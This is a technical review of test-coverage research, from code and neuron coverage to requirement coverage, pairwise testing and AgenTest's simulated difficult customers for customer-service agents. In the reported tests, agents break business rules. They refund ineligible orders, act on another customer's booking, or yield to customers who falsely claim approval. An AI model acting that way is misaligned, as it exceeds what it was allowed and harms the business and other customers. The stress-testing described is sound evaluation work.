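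Stricter kinds of coverage made little difference, because suites that ranked high on one kind nearly always ranked high on the others. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggested that the aviation rule may therefore increase costs without improving quality. Their evidence for this is fairly weak, because they did not measure MC/DC itself. Their random suites also rarely reached the very high levels at which some earlier studies had found that coverage starts to matter.

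Holmes later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which disputed the method of holding suite size fixed. Developers write a test because some code or behaviour lacks one, not to reach a set number of tests, so trying to improve coverage makes a suite bigger. If that is part of how coverage helps, holding size fixed removes some of the effect that researchers want to measure. In the extreme case, where size and coverage always rise together, suites of equal size would have equal coverage and there would be no correlation to find.

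Chen and colleagues also found a statistical problem in studies that look at one real fault at a time. Each test suite then either finds the fault or doesn't, and the correlation between a yes-or-no outcome and a normally distributed score can't exceed about 0.8. If 90% of suites find the fault, the maximum is 0.58, so even a perfect relationship would look moderate. This problem doesn't apply directly to the 2014 study, which measured the share of thousands of mutants that each suite killed.

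For a fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues used 231 real faults in Java programs. They went through the developers' tests in random order and kept only those that ran code the earlier ones had not. On average, the resulting suites were more likely to find the fault than random suites of the same size. Selecting tests that killed new mutants also did better than random selection. The best method was to add tests until coverage was complete and then add tests that killed more mutants.

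The two results are compatible. Coverage percentages may not show which of two finished suites of 100 tests each is better, but when a developer is choosing the next test to add, one that reaches new code is likely to be more useful than a random one. Chen and colleagues chose among existing tests, though, so their experiment is weaker evidence about how to write new ones.

### Why code coverage says little about a neural network

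A neural network, the kind of program behind every language model, does a long series of calculations on its input. The code for those calculations is short and runs much the same way whatever the input. The network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, steering cars and detecting malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of code in all 15, and for most of the networks one input was enough. In a language model, too, the same code produces the replies to "When do you open?" and "Refund my neighbour's order", so a test of the first can cover all the code involved in the second.

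Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron combines numbers from the previous layer of the network into a single output. It counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. With a threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs that ran all the code covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons, depending on the network.

As a formula, neuron coverage is

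$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \mathrm{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}|}{|N|},$$

where $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ is the set of test inputs, $t$ is the threshold, and $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 within its layer.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, illustrate this with a network that has five neurons in its middle layer and one in its output layer. For the input in their example, four of the six outputs are above 0 and one is above 0.75. Coverage is therefore 4/6, or 67%, with a threshold of 0, and 1/6, or 17%, with a threshold of 0.75. (Their printed formula requires "all" inputs to exceed the threshold where the one above requires "some". With a single input this makes no difference, but with several it would allow coverage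 to fall as the suite grew, so "some" is presumably what they meant.)

A threshold is a crude way to describe a neuron, since an output of 0.76 counts the same as an output of 1. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, describe the main attempts to improve on it. Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 on the training data:

- *k-multisection coverage* divides that range into k equal parts and counts how many of them the tests reach. With k = 10, outputs of 3.5 and 7.2 cover two parts out of ten.
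- *Boundary coverage* counts outputs outside the range. An output of 12 would cover this neuron's upper boundary.
- *Top-k coverage* counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one input.
- *Surprise adequacy* measures how different an input's whole pattern of outputs is from the patterns in the training data. Researchers can turn this into a coverage measure by dividing the possible distances into bands and counting how many bands the tests reach.
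- *NLC* (short for neural coverage) has no list of items to count. It measures how widely the outputs in each layer vary, and how much they vary together.

### Neuron coverage and errors in image models

DeepXplore altered an input until networks trained for the same task disagreed about it, which suggests that at least one of them is wrong. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. Comparing networks solves part of the oracle problem, because nobody has to label the altered pictures.

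The benefit of neuron coverage is less clear. Pei and colleagues ran the search on handwritten digits three times with higher coverage as an extra goal and three times without. The extra goal raised coverage by just over one percentage point and produced pictures that differed more from the originals, but it reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%, for example from 871 to 776. Pei and colleagues explained that without the extra goal, the search tends to find many versions of the same fault. That is plausible, but they measured variety by how much the pixels changed, which doesn't show that the search found more distinct faults.

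Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, and added a term that rewarded spreading activity more evenly across a layer's neurons. This raises coverage. They built 2,095 suites of 100 images each for eight networks. For each network and attack method, they checked at four thresholds whether the suites with higher coverage also caused more errors.

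Of the 64 results, 33 showed a negative correlation and only 2 showed a strong positive one. Both of these came from the same network under the same attack, where lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0 changed the correlation from 0.76 to −0.67. Higher coverage was also associated with less natural-looking images in 44 of the 64 results.

Neuron coverage was an unreliable guide to errors in the experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues. They concluded that raising it is likely to make a suite worse at finding defects, which goes a little further than their evidence, because 58% of the correlations were weakly positive or weakly negative. The attacks' average success rate did fall from 65% to 35% as the researchers gave more weight to spreading activity, but this may partly be because the search had to pursue two goals at once.

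### A coverage measure that can fall

NLC was an attempt to fix these problems by avoiding thresholds. Yuan and colleagues, who proposed it in 2023, wanted a measure that would describe neurons' outputs as continuous numbers and take account of how neurons work together. For a network whose layer $l$ has $m_l$ neurons, the formula is

$$\mathrm{NLC}=\sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i,j}|\mathrm{cov}(n_i,n_j)|,$$

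where $\mathrm{cov}(n_i,n_j)$ is the covariance of two neurons' outputs. The covariance of a neuron with itself is simply its variance, so with one neuron NLC measures how spread out its outputs are.

Kim and colleagues give an example in which adding tests lowers a variance-based score. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5. This violates monotonicity, one of Weyuker's axioms, and means that a developer could improve the score by deleting good tests.

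Yuan and colleagues addressed this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, it is 100 if the tests with outputs of 10 and −10 come first and 62.5 if they come last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest.

NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to work out what share of the work remains or when to stop. Although it is supposed to account for every layer, the last layer contributed over 89% of the score in all the networks Kim and colleagues tested. They suggest reporting each layer separately, and they propose a different formula, based on the determinant of the covariance matrix, that would better describe the relationships between neurons. They acknowledge that this formula wouldn't solve the basic problems. A measure with no list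 of items to cover may still be useful for comparing test suites or guiding a search, but it is hard to use as an adequacy criterion.

### Neuron coverage in language models

Most of this research used image models. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures, including basic neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage and NLC, on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The models, such as BERT, T5 and LLaMA, date from 2018 to 2023 and have at most 7 billion weights, so they are old and small by current standards. The tasks were four kinds of text classification, plus translation and summarisation.

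To find out whether coverage responds to errors, Ren and colleagues altered 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly, in two ways. Some changes, such as "Htow" for "How", left the model's answer the same, while others, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", made it wrong. If coverage were good at revealing errors, the changes that caused wrong answers should have increased coverage much more than the harmless ones.

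Harmless and harmful changes to the texts raised coverage by almost the same amount. In models with the same basic design as GPT-2 and LLaMA, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with harmless changes and 22.1 with harmful ones. Across all the measures and types of model, the average difference was only 0.32 percentage points in the study's main finding, or 0.28 in the calculation in its text. Many of the differences were statistically significant but too small to be of much practical use. Coverage rose mainly because the altered texts were new to the model, whether or not they caused errors.

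Coverage was better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with two sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them. They expected the different texts to have the highest coverage, followed by the larger altered set and then the smaller one. This order held in 26 of 33 comparisons for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. NLC and its order-dependent version accounted for 6 of the 11 exceptions.

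They also tested whether coverage responds to a mix of categories, and it responded as expected in 30 of 33 comparisons. On BERT, for example, 2,500 texts from one category gave a boundary coverage of 39.9%. Doubling the texts from that category raised coverage only to 42.0%, but 5,000 texts split between two categories gave 49.6%.

In the first of these comparisons, Ren and colleagues used a kind of ranking that Kim and colleagues had already criticised Yuan and colleagues for using. Altered copies of a few images may look repetitive to a person but produce varied responses in a network, and a varied suite made up of unusual cases can still leave most normal behaviour untested. The ranking seems reasonable for detecting near-duplicates, which a team would want to know about. But agreement with it doesn't show that coverage measures how thorough a suite is.

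Finally, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide fuzzing. Starting from 1,000 texts, they generated 10,000 altered ones through changes such as replacing words with synonyms. In the guided versions of the fuzzer, any altered text that raised coverage went back into the pool for further changes.

| How the search chose texts to alter | Altered texts that caused an error, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
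| Random changes, no guidance | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by upper-boundary coverage only | 1,801 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

Ren and colleagues give two figures for the gain from using all three measures, 4.56% in the abstract and 3.35% in the introduction. Their results support the first. The guided search found 2,045 errors, 456 more than the 1,589 that random changes found. This is a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more errors.

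That is a bigger improvement than the headline figure shows, but it may not be worth the time it takes. At the same success rate, about 2,900 more random changes would also have found 456 more errors. The search guided by all three measures took about 265 seconds for classification and over two hours for translation and summarisation. Ren and colleagues don't report how long random changes took, so it isn't clear which method finds more errors in the same time.

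The gain may not conflict with Harel-Canada and colleagues' results, because the two studies used coverage differently. Harel-Canada and colleagues altered every image to raise coverage, while Ren and colleagues used coverage only to choose which texts to alter next. Coverage may be more useful for guiding the search for new tests than as a goal in itself.

### What structural coverage can do for an agent

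None of these experiments tested an agent that has to follow a company's rules. The errors they found were mostly wrong labels for altered pictures or texts. An agent that wrongly refunds a 45-day-old kettle may not activate any unusual neurons, because the conversation could be much like any other about a kettle. A shop that rents its model from a provider also usually can't see the neurons' outputs.

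Neuron coverage is therefore mainly of interest to people with access to a model's weights. Ren and colleagues suggest using it to choose a varied set of texts for people to label when there isn't enough money to label them all. It could also help a developer find near-duplicates in a large test suite. But a team can often measure the diversity of its inputs without looking inside the model, and some researchers have built coverage measures specifically for safety testing.

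Code coverage is still useful for the ordinary software around the model. Suppose the shop's refund tool has code for when the payment company doesn't respond. The cracked-kettle test never runs that code, and a coverage report would show this. The shop could then write a test that simulates this failure and checks that retrying doesn't refund the customer twice. If the tool also checks who owns the order, MC/DC and mutation testing can show whether the tests would detect a mistake in that check.

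A target such as "90% of lines" is less useful because developers can reach it with tests that run a lot of code but check very little, as the HSQLDB results suggest. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find parts of a program that need more tests, and consider the mutation score a better candidate for measuring a suite's quality.

The shop could also try a form of mutation testing on the agent's instructions. If it deleted the 30-day rule, the cracked-kettle test would probably still pass, which would show that the test doesn't check the rule. A test with a 45-day-old kettle should fail once the rule is gone. The shop would have to run each version several times and interpret a pass with care, because the model might refuse to refund an old kettle even without the rule.

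## Experiments on coverage of requirements, inputs and agent actions

A code coverage report can only list code that exists, so it can't show that a programmer forgot something. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, give the example of a function called rounded_avg, which a language model has to write from three instructions:

1. Return the average of the whole numbers from n through m.
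2. Round the answer to the nearest whole number and convert it to binary.
3. Return −1 if n is greater than m.

A faulty version implements the first two instructions but not the third. It passes a test with inputs 1 and 5, where the right answer is 3 (11 in binary), and this test alone runs every line, so statement coverage is 100%. A test with 7 and 5 would fail, because the function returns 0 instead of −1. But that test runs no new lines, so a developer who adds tests only to raise coverage has no reason to write it.

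### Matching tests to requirements

The alternative is to list what the program should do and check that the tests cover the list. Somebody then has to decide which tests cover which requirements. Tambon and colleagues give this job to a language model, using a measure of how surprising the model finds a test:

1. A simple program splits the prompt into requirements, roughly one per sentence.
2. The model reads the whole prompt and one test, and judges whether the test follows from the requirements. Its surprise is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to answering yes.
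3. The model judges the same test again while a technique called spotlighting makes it pay more attention to one requirement. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs the different parts of a text.)
4. If the surprise falls by more than a set threshold, the test covers that requirement.

The method repeats this for each test and each requirement that no earlier test has covered. In symbols, test $T$ covers requirement $R_i$ if

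$$H(T\mid R_i\ \text{spotlighted})-H(T\mid \text{full prompt})<\tau,$$

where $H$ is the surprise and $\tau$ is zero or slightly negative. Suppose the model gives a 60% probability to yes at first and 75% with the requirement spotlighted. Its surprise falls from 0.51 to 0.29, a change of −0.22, so the test covers the requirement if the threshold is −0.1. Tambon and colleagues tuned the threshold on a small set of examples, because spotlighting adds some noise of its own.

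For rounded_avg, the method links the test with 1 and 5 to the first two requirements, and only the test with 7 and 5 to the third. It doesn't use the program itself. The model that measures coverage has to be open, because users can't adjust a closed model's attention, but it doesn't have to be the model under test. The shop could therefore use an open model to check its tests even if its agent runs on a closed one.

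### Does requirement coverage find more faults?

Tambon and colleagues measured coverage with two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder (14 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (12 billion). They used Python problems from HumanEval+, which has short exercises, and LiveCodeBench, which has harder contest tasks. For the main experiment, they collected 156 faulty programs whose faults a small random test suite had missed. GPT-4.1-nano then wrote more tests, given either the faulty program with the unexecuted lines marked or the prompt with the uncovered requirements marked.

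| Benchmark | Guide for the new tests | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (88 faults) | Code coverage | 61% | 18% |
| HumanEval+ (88 faults) | Prompt coverage | 92% | 49% |
| LiveCodeBench (68 faults) | Code coverage | 51% | 24% |
| LiveCodeBench (68 faults) | Prompt coverage | 76% | 57% |

A test triggers a fault if the faulty program and a correct one behave differently on it. It detects the fault only if the correct program also passes and the faulty one fails, which requires the test's expected output to be correct. The gain is over 30 percentage points, although Tambon and colleagues describe it as over 30% more faults. The tests guided by prompt coverage detected 82 faults in total, against 32 for those guided by code coverage. The prompt-coverage tests missed nine of those 32, so there is some value in using both.

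This comparison probably overstates how much the coverage measure contributes. Some of the gain may come from writing tests from the specification. A model that reads a faulty program can copy its mistakes into the expected answers, which would explain why the tests guided by code coverage triggered so many faults that they didn't detect. A third group of tests, written from the same prompt with nothing marked, would have separated the two effects.

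Tambon and colleagues' statistical analysis of existing tests doesn't have this problem. For suites of three tests on HumanEval+, going from no prompt coverage to full coverage raised the chance of detecting a fault by 39 percentage points with coverage measured by Qwen, and by 15 points with coverage measured by Gemma. On LiveCodeBench, the gains were only 7 points with Qwen and 9 with Gemma. The effect shrank as suites grew, so the measure seems most useful to a team with few tests.

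These were short programming tasks with clear instructions, and Tambon and colleagues leave agents and long conversations to future work. A more basic limit for the shop is that the method stops checking a requirement once one test covers it. The cracked-kettle test might well count as covering the 30-day rule, but the shop would still need a test where the rule forbids the refund. AgenTest, described in the next section, generates tests directly from business rules.

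### How varied the inputs are

A suite can cover every requirement with tests that are nearly identical. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, studied whether more varied inputs find more faults in image models. Their best measure, geometric diversity, doesn't require running the model under test. A separate image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the measure treats each list as an arrow in space. Arrows that point in different directions span a large volume, and similar ones span a small volume. The formula is

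$$G(S)=\det(VV^{\mathsf T}),$$

where each row of $V$ describes one picture, and the result is the square of the volume. Two arrows of length 1 at right angles score 1. The arrows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which are closer together, score 0.36, and two identical arrows score 0.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped wrong answers that had similar image features and labels, and treated each group as one fault, because hundreds of wrong answers can have one cause. To check the grouping, they retrained two networks on most of the images in one group at a time. The networks then classified 67% and 69% of the held-out images in that group correctly, but only 28% and 30% of the images in other groups.

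The experiment used 60 random suites of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 pictures. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the rank correlation between geometric diversity and the number of faults found was between 0.26 and 0.39 and was statistically significant in all 15 comparisons. Basic neuron coverage correlated significantly with the number of faults found in only two of the 15.

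Geometric diversity correlated more strongly with the number of distinct faults than neuron coverage did, but the correlations were still weak. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of wrong answers. The diversity score and the fault groups both depend on the same image features, so varied pictures might fall into more groups automatically. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested for this by grouping all the test pictures, including those the network got right. Suites that covered more of these groups didn't reliably find more faults, which makes this less of a concern.

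Geometric diversity can't serve as an adequacy criterion by itself. Adding one duplicate reduces the score to zero, which violates Weyuker's monotonicity axiom, so testers have to delete duplicates first and compare only suites of the same size. The shop could apply geometric diversity to text by converting each conversation into numbers. But two conversations that differ only in whether the kettle is 12 or 45 days old would have almost the same numbers, and the shop particularly needs both.

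### Covering combinations of conditions

The shop knows which differences are likely to matter, so it could list them itself. Suppose it chooses five factors and gives each one four values:

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the order | 12 days old | 45 days old | Not yet delivered | Already refunded |
| Owner of the order | The customer | The customer's spouse | A stranger | Unclear |
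| Customer's manner | Cooperative | Vague | Insistent | Asks the amount but doesn't agree |
| Order tool's reply | Normal | Error | No reply | Incomplete record |
| Length of conversation | Under 5 messages | 5–10 | 11–20 | Over 20 |

There are 4^5 = 1,024 combinations. If the shop ran each one 20 times to allow for the agent's randomness, it would need 20,480 conversations. Pairwise testing has a more modest aim, which is that every two values from different factors should appear together in at least one test. The five factors form ten pairs, and each pair of factors has 16 pairs of values, making 160. Since one test covers ten of these, the shop needs at least 16 tests, and 16 are enough:

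11111, 12234, 13342, 14423, 21222, 22143, 23431, 24314, 31333, 32412, 33124, 34241, 41444, 42321, 43213, 44132

Each digit gives the value of one factor, in the order of the table. The code 11111 represents the cracked-kettle conversation. In 13342, an insistent customer asks for a refund on a stranger's 12-day-old order, the tool returns an incomplete record, and the conversation lasts 5–10 messages.

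No other test on the list combines an insistent customer with a stranger's order. If the agent gives in to such a customer only after 20 messages, none of the 16 tests will reveal the fault. Even an agent that gives in sooner might pass, because the incomplete record could make it refuse the refund for an unrelated reason. A pairwise suite therefore works best alongside tests that break one rule at a time and keep everything else normal, like the MC/DC tests for the refund page.

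The number of tests rises quickly if the shop wants to cover larger combinations:

| Values tested together | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160 | 16 |
| 3 | 640 | 64 |
| 4 | 1,280 | 256 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

### How many conditions it takes to cause a failure

Whether 16 tests are enough depends on how many factors usually combine to cause a failure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this for ordinary software from 1999 to 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most failures, progressively fewer failures involved three or more, and nearly all involved at most six. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) cites analyses of fault reports in which testing all pairs could detect over 70% of faults, and testing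 all combinations of three about 90%.

NIST calls testing all combinations of four to six factors "effectively exhaustive", but adds that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a summary of six studies, describes the evidence as "certainly not conclusive". *Software Fault Complexity and Implications for Software Testing* limits the claim to "variables with a small set of discrete values". This limit matters for agents because a customer's words, unlike the state of an order, don't fit that description. The shop's value "insistent" stands for an endless number of messages, and the agent may resist one and give in to another.

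Nobody seems to have shown that the NIST pattern holds for LLM agents. The nearest evidence comes from models that classify images and text. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) altered the inputs in several ways at once, for example by blurring a picture and changing its brightness. If a model is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three changes applied separately, and the changes act independently, it should be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time under all three. Because changes often interact, they trained a second model on the results for one or two changes to predict the results for three or four. The second model's overall estimates were off by less than 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer runs of the classifier.

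This suggests that small combinations are enough to estimate a classifier's average accuracy well. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, since the estimate can be good even if one combination always fails.

Combinatorial coverage has had mixed results at finding errors in image models. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl used a network to compress each picture into seven numbers, divided each number's range into five or six parts, and chose tests that reached new combinations of these parts. On handwritten digits, 7–8% of the chosen tests exposed errors, compared with about 11% of random ones. On networks that steer cars, 31–65% of the chosen tests exposed errors, compared with 16–17% of random ones. The method may help only when the features it covers are related to the errors, just as dividing the shop's conversations by product doesn't help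 to find an ownership fault.

Another option is to search for failures instead of trying to cover every combination of features. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) note in *STELLAR* that eight features of a message with five values each give over 390,000 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to run at five seconds per test. Their system starts with random combinations and keeps the ones that come closest to causing a failure. It then swaps features between them, such as the type of restaurant a driver asks for, and repeats the process. In tests on safety questions and two in-car assistants, including one from BMW, it exposed on average 2.5 times as many failures as the comparison methods, which included random and combinatorial selection.

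That makes a search attractive for finding failures quickly. But many of those failures may share a cause, even though Sorokin and colleagues removed near-identical messages. A search also has no list of items to cover, so testers can't tell from it what remains untested. The shop could run the 16 pairwise tests first and then search around any that fail.

### Coverage of an agent's actions

An agent's trace also shows what it did, which gives testers another list to cover. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes five measures:

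| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Tool coverage | The share of the available tools that the agent used |
| Decision-path coverage | The distinct sequences of actions and tool calls in the traces, as a share of the estimated number possible |
| State-space coverage | The distinct situations the agent reached, on a scale that approaches 100% but never gets there |
| Boundary coverage | The share of extreme values, such as the largest and smallest, that the agent tried for the tools' settings |
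| Model coverage | The share of the language models the agent is meant to support that the team tested |

The cracked-kettle test alone would give the shop 100% tool coverage, because the agent looks up an order and refunds it. If the shop supports only one model, model coverage would also be 100%. Boundary coverage counts only the values that the agent sends to its tools. The shop's agent sends an order number and gets the date back, so boundary coverage doesn't include the 30-day limit and wouldn't require tests with items at 29 and 30 days.

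State-space coverage is $1-e^{-s/\lambda}$, where $s$ is the number of distinct situations the agent reaches and $\lambda$ is the number the team expects. An agent that reaches the expected number scores 63%. Since the team chooses $\lambda$, a low guess raises the score, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that a team needs to do some testing before it can choose well.

Bhardwaj combines the five measures with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the fifth root. If four measures are 1.0 and one is 0.25, the result is

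$$(1\times1\times1\times1\times0.25)^{1/5}\approx0.76.$$

The ordinary average would be 0.85, so the geometric mean penalises the gap more. If any measure is zero, the overall score is zero. But 0.76 could also mean all five measures are 0.76, and a team would respond to that quite differently. It is safer to report the five numbers separately.

### The problem of unknown paths

Decision-path coverage has the most serious weakness, because nobody knows how many paths are possible. Bhardwaj notes that the number may be infinite for an open-ended agent, and suggests estimating it with a formula from ecology called Chao1:

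$$\text{estimated paths}=d+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2},$$

where $d$ is the number of distinct paths seen so far, $f_1$ the number seen exactly once and $f_2$ the number seen exactly twice. Like the Good–Turing estimate, it uses rare observations to judge how much remains unseen.

Suppose the agent has taken 20 paths, of which eight appeared once and four appeared twice. The estimated total is 20 + 64/8 = 28 paths, so coverage is 20/28, or 71%. If the next run reveals another new path, the estimate rises to about 31 and coverage falls to 67%, even though the suite has become more thorough. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this can happen and shows that the effect fades as the number of observed paths grows.

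A high score is more misleading. Suppose the shop runs the cracked-kettle script 500 times, and the agent takes one path 498 times and another twice. No path has appeared exactly once, so the formula gives an estimate of two paths in total and coverage of 100%. As with Good–Turing, the estimate applies only to the kind of conversation the shop ran.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay also runs each test many times and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate. The test passes if the whole interval is at or above a chosen threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is inconclusive otherwise.

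With a threshold of 85%, an agent that passes 45 runs out of 50 gets an inconclusive verdict, because the interval spans about 79% to 96%. At the same 90% success rate, 100 runs are still inconclusive, while 200 are just enough for a pass. If the shop sets the threshold at 95%, even 50 clean runs out of 50 are inconclusive, and the agent needs 73 clean runs to pass.

The inconclusive verdict seems worth adopting whatever coverage measure a team uses, since it stops a short run of successes from counting as proof. A suite fails if any test fails, and it can't pass if any test is inconclusive. Bhardwaj's system sends inconclusive results to a person for review, along with any suite whose coverage is below a set minimum.

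The coverage measures have less support. Bhardwaj states that higher coverage goes with finding more faults and that the experiments confirm this. Those experiments involved five models and three kinds of agent, including one for customer support, but the reported results concern tokens used, cost and response time. In a later comparison of testing methods, every agent passed every run, so there were no failures that coverage could have predicted.

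That comparison also found that deciding automatically when to stop reduced the runs per check from 100 to 22. A more detailed analysis of the traces detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while pass rates detected none. But a change in how an agent works isn't necessarily a fault, and none of these changes made an agent fail its test.

Mutation testing would be a better experiment, because it could show whether suites with higher coverage catch more faults. Bhardwaj describes suitable mutants, made by deleting an instruction, removing a tool or switching to another model. A suite kills a mutant only if the suite's verdict or the agent's behaviour differs by more than chance would explain. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are in preparation.

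## Experiments that vary how ordinary users behave

Quan and colleagues used AgenTest to test three customer-service agents from τ²-bench, which work for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Most of the failures they found appeared only when the simulated customer became less helpful. With the agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 504 conversations with a cooperative customer exposed violations of six specifications. Two more rounds with less helpful customers brought the total to 89 specifications. Many of those customers did things that ordinary people do, such as agreeing before they had heard the details or getting a fact wrong.

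### From business rules to test conversations

AgenTest collects rules from three sources:

- *The agent's instructions.* A language model extracts each rule with a supporting quotation. It then checks every passage it hasn't quoted, in case it missed a rule.
- *The tool definitions.* These imply limits on values and on the order of calls. If a refund tool needs a number that only the lookup tool can provide, the agent must look up the order first.
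- *General knowledge of the business.* The model proposes rules that nobody wrote down, such as that customers may change only their own bookings. AgenTest drops a proposal if it relies on something that doesn't exist in the agent's data, tools or instructions.

After AgenTest removed duplicates and unsuitable proposals, 369 rules remained for the three agents. It then split each rule into the situations that the rule covers. For example, one of the airline's rules allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the booking is in business class, or insurance covers the customer's reason. Each of these conditions is a separate situation to test. Cancellation is prohibited only when all four conditions fail, and AgenTest created two situations for this case, one in which the customer has no insurance and one in which the insurance doesn't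 cover the reason.

The result was 551 specifications in a format called Given–When–Then. One for the refund agent might look like this:

- *Given* that the order belongs to the customer and the item is 45 days old,
- *when* the customer asks for a refund,
- *then* the agent must not call the refund tool.

Before each conversation, AgenTest finds or creates database records that match the "given" part. It succeeded for 504 of the 551 specifications. Of the other 47, 26 were wrong and 21 needed a situation that the database couldn't represent. A language model then plays the customer. It has to make the request in the "when" part, because a conversation can't test a refund rule, for example, unless the customer asks for a refund. The model made the request and stated the necessary facts in 1,503 of 1,512 conversations.

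Afterwards, code checks the tool calls and database changes, and a model judges the parts that depend on what people said. The model has to quote its evidence, and AgenTest ignores the judgment if the quotation isn't in the trace.

Quan and colleagues also wrote 67 strategies for the simulated customer, without reference to any particular business. Some of them would suit the refund agent:

| Kind of rule | What the customer does | Example for the refund agent |
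|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Agrees before the agent lists the details | Says "yes, go ahead" before hearing the amount |
| Eligibility | Narrowly fails a condition | Has a kettle that is exactly 30 days old |
| Order of steps | Supplies a value that the agent should look up | Gives a purchase date from memory |
| Ownership | Asks for something to be done to another person's order | Wants a refund on a partner's order |
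| Truthfulness | States something false as a fact | Says a colleague has already approved the refund |

### How much the varied behaviour added

The first round used only the cooperative customer. In each of the next two rounds, AgenTest applied one strategy to each of the 504 specifications, favouring strategies that had already exposed violations. Quan and colleagues also tried choosing strategies at random.

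| Simulated customer (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | Conversations | Share with a violation | Specifications violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative only | 504 | 1.2% | 6 |
| Varied, with strategies chosen at random | 1,512 | 6.9% | 84 |
| Varied, with strategies chosen from experience | 1,512 | 7.7% | 89 |

The varied tests had three times as many conversations, so comparing 6 with 89 exaggerates the benefit. But the extra conversations can't explain most of the increase. Even if two more cooperative rounds had each exposed six new violations, the total would have been only 18. The 7.7% also includes the cooperative first round, and among only the conversations with varied customers, about 11% contained a violation.

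Choosing strategies from experience added little. Random choice found 84 violations, and the difference of five could easily be luck. A team could probably get most of the benefit by choosing at random from a good list of awkward behaviours.

Some strategies change the case as well as the customer's manner. A kettle that is exactly 30 days old is a harder test than one that is 45 days old, however politely the customer asks. So although the experiment shows that cooperative tests miss a lot, it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the way customers talk.

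With DeepSeek's model, 45 of the 89 violated specifications came from rules that neither the instructions nor the tool definitions stated. With Qwen-3.8-Flash, 44 of 121 did. One such violation is Alice adding a bag to Bob's booking. The agents broke 9 specifications on one model and 10 on the other by acting on something that belonged to another customer. Quan and colleagues treat a broken unwritten rule as a fault of the whole agent, so the fix may be new instructions or tools instead of a better model.

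### AgenTest against other ways of making tests

Quan and colleagues compared AgenTest with three alternatives. τ²-bench has 278 hand-written tasks. IntellAgent combines policies into scenarios and has a model judge the conversations. MANTRA generates tasks from a policy and the tool definitions, with exact checks on tool calls, but gives the agent a single message instead of a simulated customer.

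| Method | Runs per model | Specifications violated, DeepSeek | Specifications violated, Qwen | Reported failures that were real, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 278 | 5 | 8 | 25.0% |
| IntellAgent (airline and shop only) | About 1,020 | 20 | 41 | 46.5% |
| MANTRA | 660 | 6 | 12 | 5.7% |
| AgenTest | 1,512 | 89 | 121 | 82.6% |

The number of runs only partly explains AgenTest's lead. A random sample of 278 of its runs on DeepSeek's model would expose about 20 violated specifications on average, compared with 5 for τ²-bench. IntellAgent did slightly better than AgenTest over the first 44 runs on DeepSeek's model and the first 178 on Qwen's, because the few faults it exposed kept recurring. On DeepSeek's model, 70 of IntellAgent's 93 confirmed failures broke the same rule, which forbids stating information that came from neither the customer nor a tool.

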